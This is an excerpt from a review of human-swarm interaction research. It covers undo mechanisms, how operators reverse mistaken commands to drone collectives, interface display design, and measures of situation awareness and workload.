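Rasch, Perzl and colleagues (2024), in *Just Undo It*, compared several kinds of undo in virtual reality. Their 32 participants worked in pairs and had four minutes to stack blocks into as high a tower as possible. Tall towers tended to collapse, which gave participants plenty to undo. Each pair worked under eight conditions. They either built one tower together or built separate towers on either side of a transparent wall, and in each case they had one of four options:

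- no undo;
- selective undo, which moved one chosen block back through its earlier positions;
- individual undo, which reversed the participant's own actions in order;
- world undo, which reversed all changes in the scene in order, including the partner's.

Towers averaged 3.38 metres with world undo and 2.82 metres with selective undo. This was the only significant difference in height between the four options, so no kind of undo produced significantly taller towers than having none. The highest average, 4.05 metres, came from pairs who built together with world undo.

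Participants found it easier to recover from mistakes with individual or world undo than with selective undo or none. They also rated their workload lower, at about 34 and 35 on a 100-point scale, compared with 40 without undo and 42 with selective undo. Rasch and colleagues conclude that undo increased perceived success, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated their success significantly higher with individual and world undo than with selective undo, but not significantly higher than without undo.

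Selective undo did badly because the blocks depended on one another. A falling tower moved many blocks at once, and restoring them one at a time took about as much effort as building a new tower. One participant complained of having to remember the right order. Rasch and colleagues attribute the result to a poor fit between this version of selective undo and the task, and expect selective undo to do better where objects are more independent.

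World undo, by contrast, reversed a collapse as a whole, but when partners were building separate towers, it also reversed the other person's progress. In that case, participants felt that they disturbed each other significantly more with world undo than with any other option, and one said that the partner was "constantly undermining my efforts". They also felt closer to their partners, apparently because the interruptions reminded them that someone else was there. When pairs built together, the kind of undo made no significant difference to how disturbed they felt. Rasch and colleagues expect world undo to become much more disruptive as the number of users grows.

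Individual undo required a rule for which changes belonged to a participant. The program counted only blocks that the participant had moved directly. If one of those blocks knocked over a block that the partner had placed, the fall did not count as the participant's action. Counting such effects would have made individual undo harder to distinguish from world undo. When an operator influences a collective, there is a similar question about which of the resulting changes belong to the operator.

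### Undo that works most of the time

Several participants in the tower study said that undo made them less afraid of mistakes or more willing to take risks. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) had argued in *Alas I am Undone* that this can backfire if undo sometimes fails. Their example was Microsoft Word 5.1, where undo worked reliably except that switching to or from the outline view disabled it. People who are used to a dependable undo take more chances and so make more mistakes, including some that they can't reverse and would have avoided with more care.

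Word 6 fixed that fault and let users undo up to 100 steps, but this created a new danger. Users who went back too far could return with redo, unless they accidentally pressed the space bar first. The program treated that as a new edit and discarded the whole redo list. Dix and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo, though they still think an undo that works 99% of the time is probably better than none. They argue from examples and did not measure how users behaved.

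Even a perfect undo is useful only if the user knows they have made a mistake, as Thimbleby (1991) pointed out. The tower study largely met this condition by design, because a collapsing tower is easy to notice.

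## Reversing a command while the group keeps moving

A program can usually restore a document because it changes only when somebody edits it, but a collective keeps changing while its operator works out that a command was a mistake. By the time a correction arrives, drones have flown to the wrong places and used time and battery charge that cannot be recovered. Drones outside the hub receive the correction late or never, while those in the hub keep recruiting one another from the state the mistake left them in. Even restoring the collective's earlier state would not be quite right, because without the command it would have moved on from that state by now.

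### What cancelling leaves behind

Operators in the drone task could cancel only abandon commands, so they could not directly reverse an investigate command. That command added ten supporters to a site, and the only way to remove them was to abandon the site, which also removed all its other supporters.

Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) tested two later versions of the abstract display in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*. They write that cancelling "nullifies" an abandon command for a particular collective and site. This implies that the collective at least stops ignoring the site, but the site probably does not get its supporters back. In the model Cody and colleagues describe, a drone clears its record of recent messages whenever it changes state, and an uncommitted drone has no preferred site. The interface would have to store which drones had supported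 the site and send each one back, and the model has no step for this.

Suppose that 50 of a collective's 200 drones favour site A, 30 favour site B and 120 are uncommitted. The operator abandons A by mistake, which frees its 50 supporters, and B's supporters recruit 20 of them before the cancel command arrives. The operator then tries to rebuild support for A. The table assumes that cancelling only lifts the ban on A and that nothing else changes in the meantime.

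| | Favour A | Favour B | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| The operator abandons A | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| B recruits 20 drones | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| The cancel lifts the ban | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Five investigate commands for A | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A has 50 supporters again, but B now has 50 too, which leaves it only 10 drones short of the 60 it needs for a quorum, compared with 30 short before the mistake. An operator who looks only at A might miss this and think that the repair is complete. If A has a value of 1 and B a value of 0.8, the simple inhibition formula gives A's supporters a 0.12 probability of giving up at each encounter before the mistake and 0.20 after the repair. The probability for B's supporters is 0.25 both times, so A has lost most of its advantage.

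The operator could try to restore A's lead of 20 as well. That would take 70 supporters, or seven investigate commands, and the collective would commit to A before reaching that number. This is fine if A is the best site, but not if the operator wanted the drones to keep looking.

A later cancel may achieve nothing. One of Bhagat Smith and colleagues' displays predicts the effect of an abandon command by dividing the freed drones among the remaining sites in proportion to their current support. Here B is the only other site, so it would gain all 50 drones and reach a total of 80, well past the quorum.

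Operators rarely used the cancel button. Bhagat Smith and colleagues give an average of 0.4 cancellations for an earlier experiment with the original abstract display, and 0.1 and 0.02 for their own two versions. Cancellations were rare in the earlier experiment even though, on average, 43.6% of the sites that operators abandoned in a trial were the most valuable ones. Some of these abandon commands may have been deliberate, since the operator had to stop two collectives from choosing the same site, but others were probably mistakes that the operator never noticed.

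### Points of no return

Once the operator issues the decide command, nobody can reverse the decision. A collective can also reach this point on its own by detecting a quorum. After the collective has reached a decision, the interface removes all earlier commands from its log, as Roundtree and colleagues explain, so the operator has no abandon command left to cancel.

In Cody and colleagues' model, a drone cannot reverse its commitment even while a reversal is still physically possible. A committed drone prepares to move, flies to the new site and becomes uncommitted again only after it arrives. No rule returns it to favouring or exploring. But the hub stays in its old place for a while after the commitment, so a designer could add a command that reopens the decision. That command would have to spread through the hub faster than the commitment does, or some drones would leave while others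 stayed.

How fast a command spreads depends heavily on how the robots pass it on. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, compares two ways of steering a swarm through a leader robot. In her example, an instruction takes 20 iterations to spread if the other robots recognise it as the leader's and relay it as such, but 4,000 if they only average their behaviour with that of their neighbours, without knowing that one of them is a leader. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, cite differences of up to a thousandfold between ways of conveying a command. A command to reopen a decision would need the faster kind. But a mistaken instruction would spread just as quickly, and Sycara warns that recognised leaders may reduce the resilience a swarm gets from having no central control.

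Making some decisions final also makes sense because the group has to finish. In the beacon experiment by Ashcraft and colleagues, the swarm failed to settle on a site in seven of the 36 runs where operators could have up to eight beacons in place, compared with one of the 36 runs where they were limited to a single beacon. An operator who can reopen a decision at any time could also keep the group from settling, even after it has agreed.

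Other collectives can also make it too late to undo a command. If a neighbouring collective moves to site A while the ban is in force, cancelling the ban is pointless. The operator may still be able to compensate for a wrong move, but this uses up the second of the collective's two choices and requires a better site within range of its new hub.

### When waiting is better than a quick reversal

Reversing a mistake as fast as possible is not always best, although these examples suggest that it is. Research on neglect benevolence shows that a swarm can benefit from time to settle between commands.

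Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe how a second command can add to the disturbance from the first. Their 21 participants steered a swarm of 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find targets. When the operator broadcast a heading, each robot received it with a random angular error. The robots then averaged their headings with those of their neighbours every two seconds, until connected robots moved in the same direction. Each new heading introduced the error again, so an operator who sent the swarm east and immediately corrected this to west would scatter the robots a second time before they had recovered.

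Scattering matters because a robot could sense its neighbours only within 4 metres. Two robots that start 2 metres apart and move directly away from each other at the simulation's speed of 0.5 metres per second reach that limit in two seconds. Beyond it they can no longer average their headings, and the swarm may break up. The operator could order the robots to close up, but doing so too early or too often left the swarm further off the intended heading.

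The evidence that operators benefited from waiting is indirect. When messages took 10 seconds each way, participants sent fewer commands (17.76 on average, compared with 27.81 without delay) and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found fewer targets, so a well-connected swarm did not guarantee a better search. Participants who often ordered the robots to move closer together found about as many targets as those who mostly let the headings settle.

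Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally and proved that it holds for a class of linear systems. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send a command. If the aim is to reach a new goal as soon as possible, the condition for waiting is simple. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the swarm after the operator has waited *t* seconds, and let *T*(*x*) be the time it needs to reach the new goal if the command arrives in state *x*. Waiting is worthwhile if

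*t* + *T*(*x*(*t*)) < *T*(*x*(0)).

A single robot is 10 metres from its goal and slows down as it approaches, covering about a tenth of the remaining distance each second. The operator wants it to stop instead at a point 8 metres ahead, on the way to the old goal. If the operator sends the new goal immediately, the robot starts slowing down for it and takes about 44 seconds to come within 10 centimetres. If the operator waits and sends the command just before the robot passes the point, it gets there in about 16 seconds. But if the new goal were behind the robot, every second of waiting would make the journey longer. A reversal often sends the group back the way it came, and then waiting helps only if the group needs time to regain its cohesion.

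Sycara gives two examples with whole swarms. In one, the swarm split when a command was sent as soon as the goal changed, and only four robots reached the new goal. When the command was delayed, all of them reached it. In the other, robots had to change formation, and the best time to send the command was after 20.6 seconds, while 10.0 seconds was too early. Sycara adds that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits.

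Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants learned to approximate the best moment to act, and that displays could help by showing the quantities on which the robots were converging. According to Li and colleagues, however, the participants in that study nearly always acted too early.

In a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli showed that even with the same instructions, changing only when some robots update their estimates can shift the value the whole swarm agrees on. A command and its exact reversal could therefore have a lasting effect if they disturb that timing.

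These studies concerned movement and formations, and the case for waiting is weaker when a collective is choosing between sites. In the illustration above, B can recruit A's former supporters for as long as the ban lasts, so the operator should cancel it at once. Waiting may still help when the operator then rebuilds support for A. The drones sent by the first two or three investigate commands start recruiting for A, and an operator who waits to see how many others join them may not need all five commands.

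### Predicting where the robots will be

Delay makes a reversal later and harder to time. Suppose the delay is 10 seconds in each direction, as in Walker and colleagues' study, and the operator reverses a mistaken heading as soon as its effect appears on the screen. The robots receive the mistaken command after 10 seconds, the operator sees the effect after 20, and the reversal arrives after 30. By then the robots have followed the wrong heading for 20 seconds and travelled about 10 metres, a tenth of the width of the search area.

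To compensate for the delay, Walker and colleagues tested a display that drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, in the position it would reach 20 seconds later if it kept its speed and heading. Since the picture of the swarm was 10 seconds old, the shadow was 10 seconds ahead of the real robot. After the operator sent a command, the prediction extended only to the moment the command would take effect, so three seconds later it covered the next 17 seconds. The operator could therefore see where the robots would be when they received the command, but not how they would respond to it.

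Each participant searched once under each of three conditions. On average, they found 19.86 of the 40 targets without delay, 16.71 with delay, and 18.86 with delay and the predictive display. Delay alone significantly reduced the number found, while the result with the predictive display did not differ significantly from the result without delay. This is encouraging, but a study of 21 people could easily miss a small remaining loss, and Walker and colleagues do not report a direct test of the predictive display against delay alone.

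This kind of display mainly helps an operator decide when to undo a command. In the drone task, the operator would also need to know how the reversal would affect support for each site. Extending each drone's path in a straight line cannot show this, because support depends on which drones meet in the hub.

### Preventing the mistake

Since a group can rarely undo a command completely, it may be better to stop a mistaken command before it reaches the robots. The table compares four ways of doing this against cancelling the command afterwards.

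| Control | When it is the better choice | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum support before "decide" | The choice is final and the robots need time to examine the options | None if support is already high enough, otherwise the wait until it is |
| Limit on repeated commands | Operators repeat commands because they cannot see the effect | None up to the limit, but repairs may take longer |
| Confirmation | The command is rare and hard to reverse | A few seconds each time, even when the command is right |
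| Delay before execution | The operator is likely to notice the error within seconds | The full delay each time |
| Cancelling afterwards | Errors are rare, or the operator cannot recognise them in advance | None for correct commands, but possibly a long repair after an error |

The drone task already required a minimum level of support, with a 30% threshold for a decide command. The interface also rejected investigate commands for sites outside the collective's range and abandon commands for newly discovered sites that had no value yet. In the experiment with the original abstract display, decide commands picked the best site 96.9% of the time. The threshold applied throughout, so this figure does not show how much it helped. The threshold also does not depend on the site's quality. In the illustration, B needs only ten more supporters before the operator can choose it.

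Roundtree and colleagues recommend limiting repeated commands, but a limit could hinder a correction. Rebuilding A's support took five investigate commands, and a limit of three would have left it at 30. It may be better to remove the operator's reason for repeating a command. Bhagat Smith and colleagues put a red X over each abandoned site, where the original display had only a red outline. With the original display, operators issued 2.7% more abandon commands than there were abandoned sites. With the two new versions of the display, the excess was 0.1% or less.

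The new versions also warned operators before they acted. The Simple version used a symbol to show whether a command would probably have a good, neutral or bad effect, and the Informed version showed the expected changes in more detail. The most valuable sites made up 6.9% of abandoned sites with Simple and 13.2% with Informed, down from the 43.6% mentioned earlier, while average decision time rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 minutes. But the redesign changed several things at once and the comparison is with an earlier experiment, so the warnings may not account for the whole drop.

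Neither version asked for confirmation or delayed execution, so the case for those two controls rests on reasoning. Confirmation suits the decide command, which operators issued less than once per decision. They issued investigate commands more often, 1.9 to 3.5 times per decision, and would probably start confirming them without thinking if they had to confirm several for each of four collectives. Li and colleagues' interface for planning a swarm's route used confirmation sparingly, for a button that moved the participant on to the next map.

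If the system delays a command before sending it, the operator can undo it completely during the delay, because no robot has received it yet. Some e-mail programs similarly hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". In the drone task, a five-second hold would add about 2% to a decision that takes 4.4 minutes. It would give the operator time to spot slips in the command log, such as clicking on the wrong site, but not misjudgements that become apparent only from what the drones do later. The cancel button should work without a delay, since the damage may grow while the operator waits.

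### Whether easy undo makes operators careless

People who trust an undo button may take more chances. Dix and colleagues argued this about word processors, and several participants in the tower-building study said it of themselves. This would be more serious with a collective, because undoing a command restores much less. An operator who believes that cancelling puts everything back might abandon a site just to see what happens.

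Some results from the drone task seem to support this concern but have a simpler explanation. With the original abstract display, operators were nearly always right when they used the irreversible decide command, but they often removed the best site with the abandon command, which they could cancel. They could decide only after 30% of the drones had come to favour a site, but could abandon one as soon as it had a value. They also issued only about one abandon command for every ten decisions in which they intervened, which does not look like casual use. With the two later versions, they abandoned sites about ten times as often, yet a much smaller share of those sites were the best ones.

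Ashcraft and colleagues' beacons offer some further evidence, because each one expired after about seven seconds and so needed no undo button. Participants who could have eight beacons in place at once used an average of 19.5 per minute, out of a possible 67. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that people were often conservative. Still, the runs in which the swarm never settled show that too many temporary commands can do harm.

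Neither experiment compared the same command with and without an undo, so its effect on operators' carelessness is unknown. Designers can avoid giving operators a false sense of security by labeling the button accurately. If it only lifts the ban on a site, "allow this site again" would be more accurate than "cancel assignment".

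## What supplementary information shows and how operators reach it

In the drone task, the operator had to check several parts of the screen to work out whether a command had been a mistake, and some of the information appeared only after a click.

Both displays have a map in the middle, a panel for sending commands, and an area for the command log and system messages. The map shows each collective's hub and every site the drones have discovered. In the individual-robot display, which draws every drone, a site's icon starts white and turns green once at least two drones have assessed the site. A brighter green means a higher value. The drones are yellow while uncommitted, green while they favour a site, and blue once they have committed to it or set off. The abstract display draws no drones and instead divides each hub icon into quarters, one for each drone state. A quarter gets brighter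 as more drones enter that state. Site icons are half green, for the value, and half blue, for the support from whichever collective favours the site most.

A left click on a hub puts borders around the sites within its range. They are yellow for explored sites that no drones currently favour, white for favoured sites and red for sites the collective has abandoned. A right click on a hub opens a pop-up window showing the number of drones in each state, and a right click on a site opens one showing the percentage of each collective that supports that site. Roundtree and colleagues class both the borders and the windows as supplementary information.

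The table sorts all these items by the question they help to answer.

| Operator's question | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the group doing? | Drone colours or hub icon, with exact numbers in the windows | How many drones are out of contact |
| Why is it doing that? | The value of each site and its current support | Who recruited whom, and how distance affected the result |
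| What will it do next? | In the abstract display, a blue outline once a site has over 30% support and a green one once the move begins | Any forecast before support reaches 30% |
| What did my command do? | Command log, red borders and messages refusing invalid commands | The change in support that the command caused |

The interface provides the least information on the last question. Each log entry has a dot that is green while the command is in force and red once it is complete. The dot for an investigate command eventually turns red, but the dot for an abandon command stays green. If the interface refuses a command, a message explains why, for instance that a site has too little drone support for a decide command. The operator can therefore find out whether the interface accepted a command, but not how many supporters a site gained or lost because of it.

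The colours do not help much either. In the individual-robot display, green can mean a valuable site, a drone that favours a site or a command still in force. A successful abandon command produces a green dot in the log and a red border on the map. The March 2020 design guidance recommends limiting colours to about seven, but has no rule about giving one colour several meanings.

### Windows, icons and individual drones

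Designers put information in windows so that it takes up space only when the operator wants it, but operators left the windows open for long periods. Under the consensus model, the window for the site that the collective eventually chose was open for 22% of the decision time in the individual-robot display and 31% in the abstract display. Under the baseline model, where the operator makes the final choice, the figures rose to 51% and 44%, according to Roundtree and colleagues. The increase makes sense because an operator waiting to send a decide command needs to know when support reaches 30%.

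The experiment itself also encouraged operators to open windows. During the task, the researchers tested operators' situation awareness with questions called awareness probes, such as which collectives were investigating a particular site. Answering 16 of the 24 probes relied on information in the windows, so operators might have opened fewer windows without the probes.

Another reason to open a window was to see exact numbers. Brightness lets operators compare sites at a glance, but they can't tell from a shade of blue whether support is 20% or 25%. The blue half of a site icon also shows only the highest support from any collective, without identifying that collective. If two collectives have the site within range, the operator has to open the window to find out which one is about to choose it. Roundtree and colleagues suggested putting the missing information on the hub icon, so that "F8"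 would mean that most of the collective favours site 8. They also suggested using letters to label either collectives or sites and numbers for the other, since operators sometimes confused collective III with site 3.

When the display draws every drone, drones flying back and forth between a hub and the sites it favours form visible streams, so the operator can see where support is growing without opening a window. Roundtree and colleagues think this is why operators with the individual-robot display had fewer windows open. They doubt this would help in collectives of more than 10,000 robots, where the streams would merge into a solid mass.

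A display can also summarise a group and still show its shape. In an experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, people predicted a swarm's future state from one of four displays. One showed the position and heading of every robot, one showed only an ellipse around the swarm, and two showed selected "leader" robots. People predicted the swarm's spatial properties most accurately with the full display and the ellipse. The ellipse also requires far less data, which helps when the link to the robots is slow. But it would be less useful in the drone task, where a collective can spread over its whole search area and the operator mainly needs to know which site the drones support.

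Information can also reach the operator without a click or even a glance. Roundtree and colleagues mention an earlier study of a reconnaissance mission in which colours, written and spoken messages, and vibrations conveyed a swarm's status. Operators identified and responded to the signals with 99.9% accuracy. These signals would suit rare events that need attention soon, such as a collective about to commit to the wrong site, but would be a poor way to report the constantly changing support for 16 sites.

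### The cost in screen space

Roundtree and colleagues measured clutter as the share of the screen that objects cover:

clutter = (area of everything on display ÷ area of the screen) × 100%

They measured areas in pixels on a screen of 2,073,600 pixels, which corresponds to 1,920 by 1,080. The table lists the main areas and the percentage of the screen each takes up.

| Item | Area in pixels | Share of the screen |
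|---|---|---|
| Panels, toolbars and other fixed parts | 493,414 | 23.8% |
| All four hubs | 9,856 | 0.5% |
| One site icon | 1,720, or 2,350 with a border | 0.1% |
| All 800 drones | 51,200 | 2.5% |
| One hub window | 25,740 | 1.2% |
| One site window | 32,922 | 1.6% |

Two site windows cover more of the screen than all 800 drones, so an operator who opens two windows because the abstract display omits the drones saves no space. Average clutter was slightly higher with the abstract display. In the 15 seconds before a probe, under the consensus model, it was 31.4%, compared with 30.2% with the individual-robot display, a statistically significant difference.

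The areas also give a rough idea of how many windows operators had open. With 16 sites on the map, five of them with borders, the area starts at about 28.2% for the individual-robot display and about 25.7% for the abstract display. The averages then correspond to roughly one open site window with the individual-robot display and three or four with the abstract display. The highest value with the abstract display was 53%, which would require about 17 of the 20 possible windows to be open.

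As collectives grow, the drones take up more of the screen relative to the windows, which stay the same size. At 64 pixels per drone, 10,000 drones would cover 31% of the screen if none overlapped, the same area as 19 site windows.

Clutter near the point of interest probably matters more than the total, since a window opens close to the hub or site it describes. Roundtree and colleagues therefore also measured clutter within 500 metres of the hub or site in each probe. This area is a circle with a radius of about 254 pixels on the screen, and one site window can cover 16% of it. Clutter averaged about 34% and 35% for the two displays, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had not recorded where the windows were, so they counted each one in full, as if none overlapped, and some values reached an impossible 177%.

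A clutter percentage measures how much space information takes up, so a window with the answer to a question counts the same as one that hides the site the operator is looking for. Operators with the abstract display had more clutter but also answered more probes correctly, perhaps because the extra windows contained the answers.

### When the display contradicts a command

The supplementary information sometimes made a successful command look like a failure because a few drones got lost when their hub moved. These drones missed any later command to abandon a site, but the site window still counted them as supporters.

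Suppose that four of the 200 drones are lost in this way. The log lists the abandon command as active and the site has a red border, but the window shows 2% support. The operator may also see drones still flying to the site in the individual-robot display. An operator who checks the command in the window could easily conclude that it has not worked and send it again. The second command has no effect, because the collective already ignores the site and the lost drones cannot receive either message.

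Some operators repeated abandon commands. Under the consensus model, the number of these commands exceeded the number of abandoned sites by 1.2% with the individual-robot display and 2.7% with the abstract one. At least half of the operators never repeated an abandon command, but for some the excess reached 25% in hard decisions. Under the baseline model, the excess was 6.9% with the individual-robot display and 6.5% with the abstract one, and in hard decisions it rose to 13.3% and 10.9%.

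Roundtree and colleagues suggest that leftover support shown in the window led to these repeats, but they did not test this, and some of their figures fit it poorly. Operators repeated the command more under the baseline model, even though they had a site's window open less often when they abandoned the site. Under that model, the window was open in 8% of cases with the individual-robot display and 27% with the abstract one, compared with 24% and 34% under the consensus model. The explanation could still be right, since operators may have opened the window afterwards to check, and the difference in window use between the models was not significant.

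Lost drones may be only part of the problem. Supporters that are flying when the operator sends the command keep their preference until they return, so support can fall slowly even if every drone gets back. In hard decisions, where the best sites are furthest away, these drones make longer trips, which could help explain why repeats were more common there. Comparing each collective's first and second decisions could separate the two causes. No drone can have got lost in this way before the first move, so repeats at that stage must have another cause. Roundtree and colleagues compare easy and hard decisions, but not first and second ones.

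Along with showing zero support for an abandoned site, they proposed placing a red bar over the collective that abandoned it, so that the operator can still see whether the site would suit another collective nearby. In September 2020, they added that the display could give the number of lost drones. The table compares these options for the example with four lost drones.

| What the window shows | What the operator may conclude | What is wrong or missing |
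|---|---|---|
| 2% support | The command failed | The collective is in fact ignoring the site |
| 0% support | The command worked | Four drones are still exploring the site |
| 0% support and a red bar | The command worked for this collective, and others can still choose the site | Four drones are still exploring the site |
| "Abandoned, 4 robots out of contact" | The command worked, but four robots have not heard it | Nothing, if the system can count them correctly |

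Showing zero would probably prevent some repeats, and it would correctly indicate that the collective can no longer choose the site, because the command rules it out at once. But it would often understate how many drones still favour the site, because that number falls only as drones return to the hub.

An operator who wants to cancel the abandon command needs the second figure. Suppose 50 drones favoured the site and only ten have been back to the hub since the operator abandoned it. If the operator cancels now, the other 40 may never receive the abandon message, and the site keeps most of its support. If all 50 have been back, cancelling saves none of it. If the window shows zero in both cases, the operator can't tell whether cancelling would still preserve any support.

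The fuller message is therefore better, although it may be hard to produce in a real system. A simulator tracks every drone's position, but a real hub only records which drones have reported back, so it can't immediately distinguish a lost drone from a late or broken one. "Abandoned, 4 robots not heard from since" would be accurate in all three cases, and the system could change this to "out of contact" once the drones have been away longer than any normal trip.

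Roundtree and colleagues also suggest that the individual-robot display could stop drawing lost drones after a while. This would remove a source of confusion, but also the only sign on the map that some drones are missing.

### The 2024 redesign

Bhagat Smith and colleagues presented their two versions of the abstract display at RO-MAN 2024, a conference on human-robot interaction. They relied on the red X over each abandoned site instead of adopting the zero, and they split the area for monitoring commands into two panes.

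The biggest change was to the hub icon, which contained much of what operators had looked for in the windows. In the Simple version, a vertical bar replaced the four quarters. Its yellow part grew as more drones favoured the leading site, whose number appeared below, and a dotted line marked the 50% threshold. An orange part then showed how many drones had committed. The Informed version added a second bar, in blue, showing the likelihood that the collective would choose the best site it had found.

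Previews of a command's effect appeared once the operator had picked a command, a hub and a site. The Simple preview used a tick, a dash or a prohibition sign. The Informed preview showed arrows beside the two bars, with a lightly shaded area for the size of the expected change.

Bhagat Smith and colleagues used simple rules for these forecasts. The symbols in Simple depended on which sites had the highest and lowest values. If two collectives are heading for the same excellent site, one has to give it up, but Simple would presumably mark the command to do so as a bad move. For an investigate command, which sent 20 drones in this study, Informed counted 20 new supporters. It left out the supporters those drones would then recruit, so it probably underestimated the command's effect. Bhagat Smith and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based only on the collective's current state may have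 been inaccurate.

The 25 participants opened and closed site windows much less often than operators in the earlier experiment. They right-clicked sites an average of 12.5 times with Simple and 11.2 times with Informed, down from 82.4. Right clicks on hubs hardly changed, at 37.7 and 27.5 compared with 30.6, even though the redesign had mainly improved the hub icon. The earlier counts may combine an easy and a hard trial, while the new ones are averages per trial. If so, the drop for sites was smaller than it looks, and clicks on hubs went up.

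Participants also sent about twice as many commands per decision as before (4.7 with Simple and 5.4 with Informed, up from 2.6) and almost never repeated an abandon command. The X is an obvious reason for the lack of repeats, because it is hard to overlook and doesn't depend on a count of drones, but the other changes may also have helped. Probe accuracy was lower than in the earlier experiment, which had an easier task and easier questions.

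The previews show what a command is likely to do, which the original displays did not. After the operator sends the command, however, the bars move for many reasons, and neither version shows how much of the movement the command caused. A display could at least keep the forecast on screen next to the actual result. If the collective moved much further than forecast, the operator would know that something besides the command probably contributed, or that the forecast was poor.

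### What swarm experts would ask

The drone displays show what their designers thought operators would need. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, instead asked 26 people with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics what a swarm should be able to explain. They treat an explanation as an answer to an unexpected event or a failure, so they gave the experts two scenarios in which a swarm of drones was looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on the way, and in the other, it failed to find all the casualties.

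The experts suggested explanations for each problem and listed the questions they would ask to investigate it. The table shows how often each topic came up.

| Topic | In explanations | In questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the swarm | 24 | 18 |
| Route planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication between robots | 19 | 6 |
| Sensors and other hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

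Agreement came first in both columns. Experts wanted to know how many robots had detected the casualties and which features the robots agreed on. One expert also wanted to know how dominant the leading opinion was and how it would evolve. The site windows in the drone task give the current level of agreement, but operators have to remember the earlier figure to tell whether it is rising or falling. A small graph of support over time, with a mark for each command, would show the trend. It would also show whether support was already falling before the operator acted, though it would not prove that a command caused a change.

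The experts often blamed communication or hardware for a failure (35 of 100 explanations) but seldom asked about them (11 of 57 questions). If operators behave the same way, the interface should show information about lost contact without requiring a click, because few people will look for it. However, the counts come from written answers about two imaginary failures, and most respondents were academics, who may not ask the same questions as an operator during a mission.

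Some of the explanations described a swarm working as intended, such as one that had stopped to charge its batteries as planned or to avoid an obstacle. An operator who doesn't know this might send a command to get the drones moving again and disrupt a working plan. A short note giving the reason for the stop would be enough to prevent that.

But if every robot explained itself, the operator would have too much to read. Naiseh and colleagues point to a proposed remedy, the Human-Agent Explainability Architecture (HAEXA), which filters the explanations from a swarm's members to reduce the operator's mental load. They also cite a study in which 100 participants could view a swarm as individual points or as a heatmap of the area covered, and their preference depended on the task. Filtering and heatmaps both reduce detail, and either could hide four missing drones among 200. A filter for a collective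 would therefore need to let rare exceptions through even when nearly all the robots report the same thing.

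## How researchers measure whether operators understand and correct their influence

An operator may overlook or misread a display that correctly shows four drones are missing. Researchers therefore test what operators know, ask them how hard the task was, and record both the outcome and how operators used the interface. These measures give mostly indirect evidence of whether operators notice and correct their own mistakes.

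### Questions during the task

The most direct way to find out what an operator knows is to ask. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes the task without warning, hides the screen, asks what is happening and what will happen next, and checks the answers against the facts. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compared augmented-reality and mobile interfaces for working with a robot. At three points, the headset display turned white, the robot paused, and participants answered three questions about the robot and three about their surroundings.

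*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews and recommends SAGAT as the best current method. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with proper freezes and enough participants. These figures assume the expected differences were real and don't measure how often SAGAT finds a difference where none exists.

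Reviews disagree on whether freezing the task to ask questions disturbs it. None of 11 studies that checked found harm to performance or workload, but according to one review, freezes may affect both performance and awareness. In a study of corrections, the content of the questions could also be a problem, because a question about site 4, for example, might lead the operator to discover a mistake there.

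Researchers ask real-time questions while the task continues. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators can look up the answer on the display, and the researcher records accuracy and response time. Operators may also postpone a question until they are less busy, so the method tends to test them when they are likely to do better. According to Moens and colleagues, SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences, and six of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or increased workload.

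The drone task also used real-time questions. The first came after 50 seconds and the others followed at one-minute intervals, so operators could predict them, and Roundtree and colleagues suspect that some opened windows in preparation. The questions also interrupted operators, so a wrong answer may reflect bad timing. Under the consensus model, operators were in the middle of an action for 13% of questions with the individual-robot display and 47% with the abstract one. Under the baseline model, the figures were 28% and 67%.

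Researchers typically asked operators whether support for a certain site would decrease, not whether the operator's own command was the cause. To test whether operators understood their influence, researchers would have to ask something like "Would support for site 1 be falling if you had not sent your last command?" They could find the correct answer by running a second simulation without the command.

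### Workload, trust and self-rated understanding

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the researcher can weight and combine the ratings into one score. Two conditions can have similar overall scores because differences in their components offset each other. With the individual-robot display, overall workload was 62.1 under the consensus model and 60.4 under the baseline model. Physical demand contributed more to the score under the baseline model (6.1 points against 1.7), but frustration contributed less (3.8 against 7.4).

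Participants usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, so one score covers both the quiet periods and the minute when something went wrong. A low score is also ambiguous, because an operator who never notices a mistake may find the task easy.

Situation awareness has its own questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Participants rate ten items from 1 to 7, and the researcher calculates

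SART score = *U* − (*D* − *S*),

where *U* is the sum of three ratings of understanding, *D* of three ratings of how demanding the situation is, and *S* of four ratings of the attention the person can give it. Suppose two operators both have *U* = 15 and *S* = 20, but one rates demand at 8 and the other at 14. Their scores are 27 and 21, although neither reports understanding more than the other.

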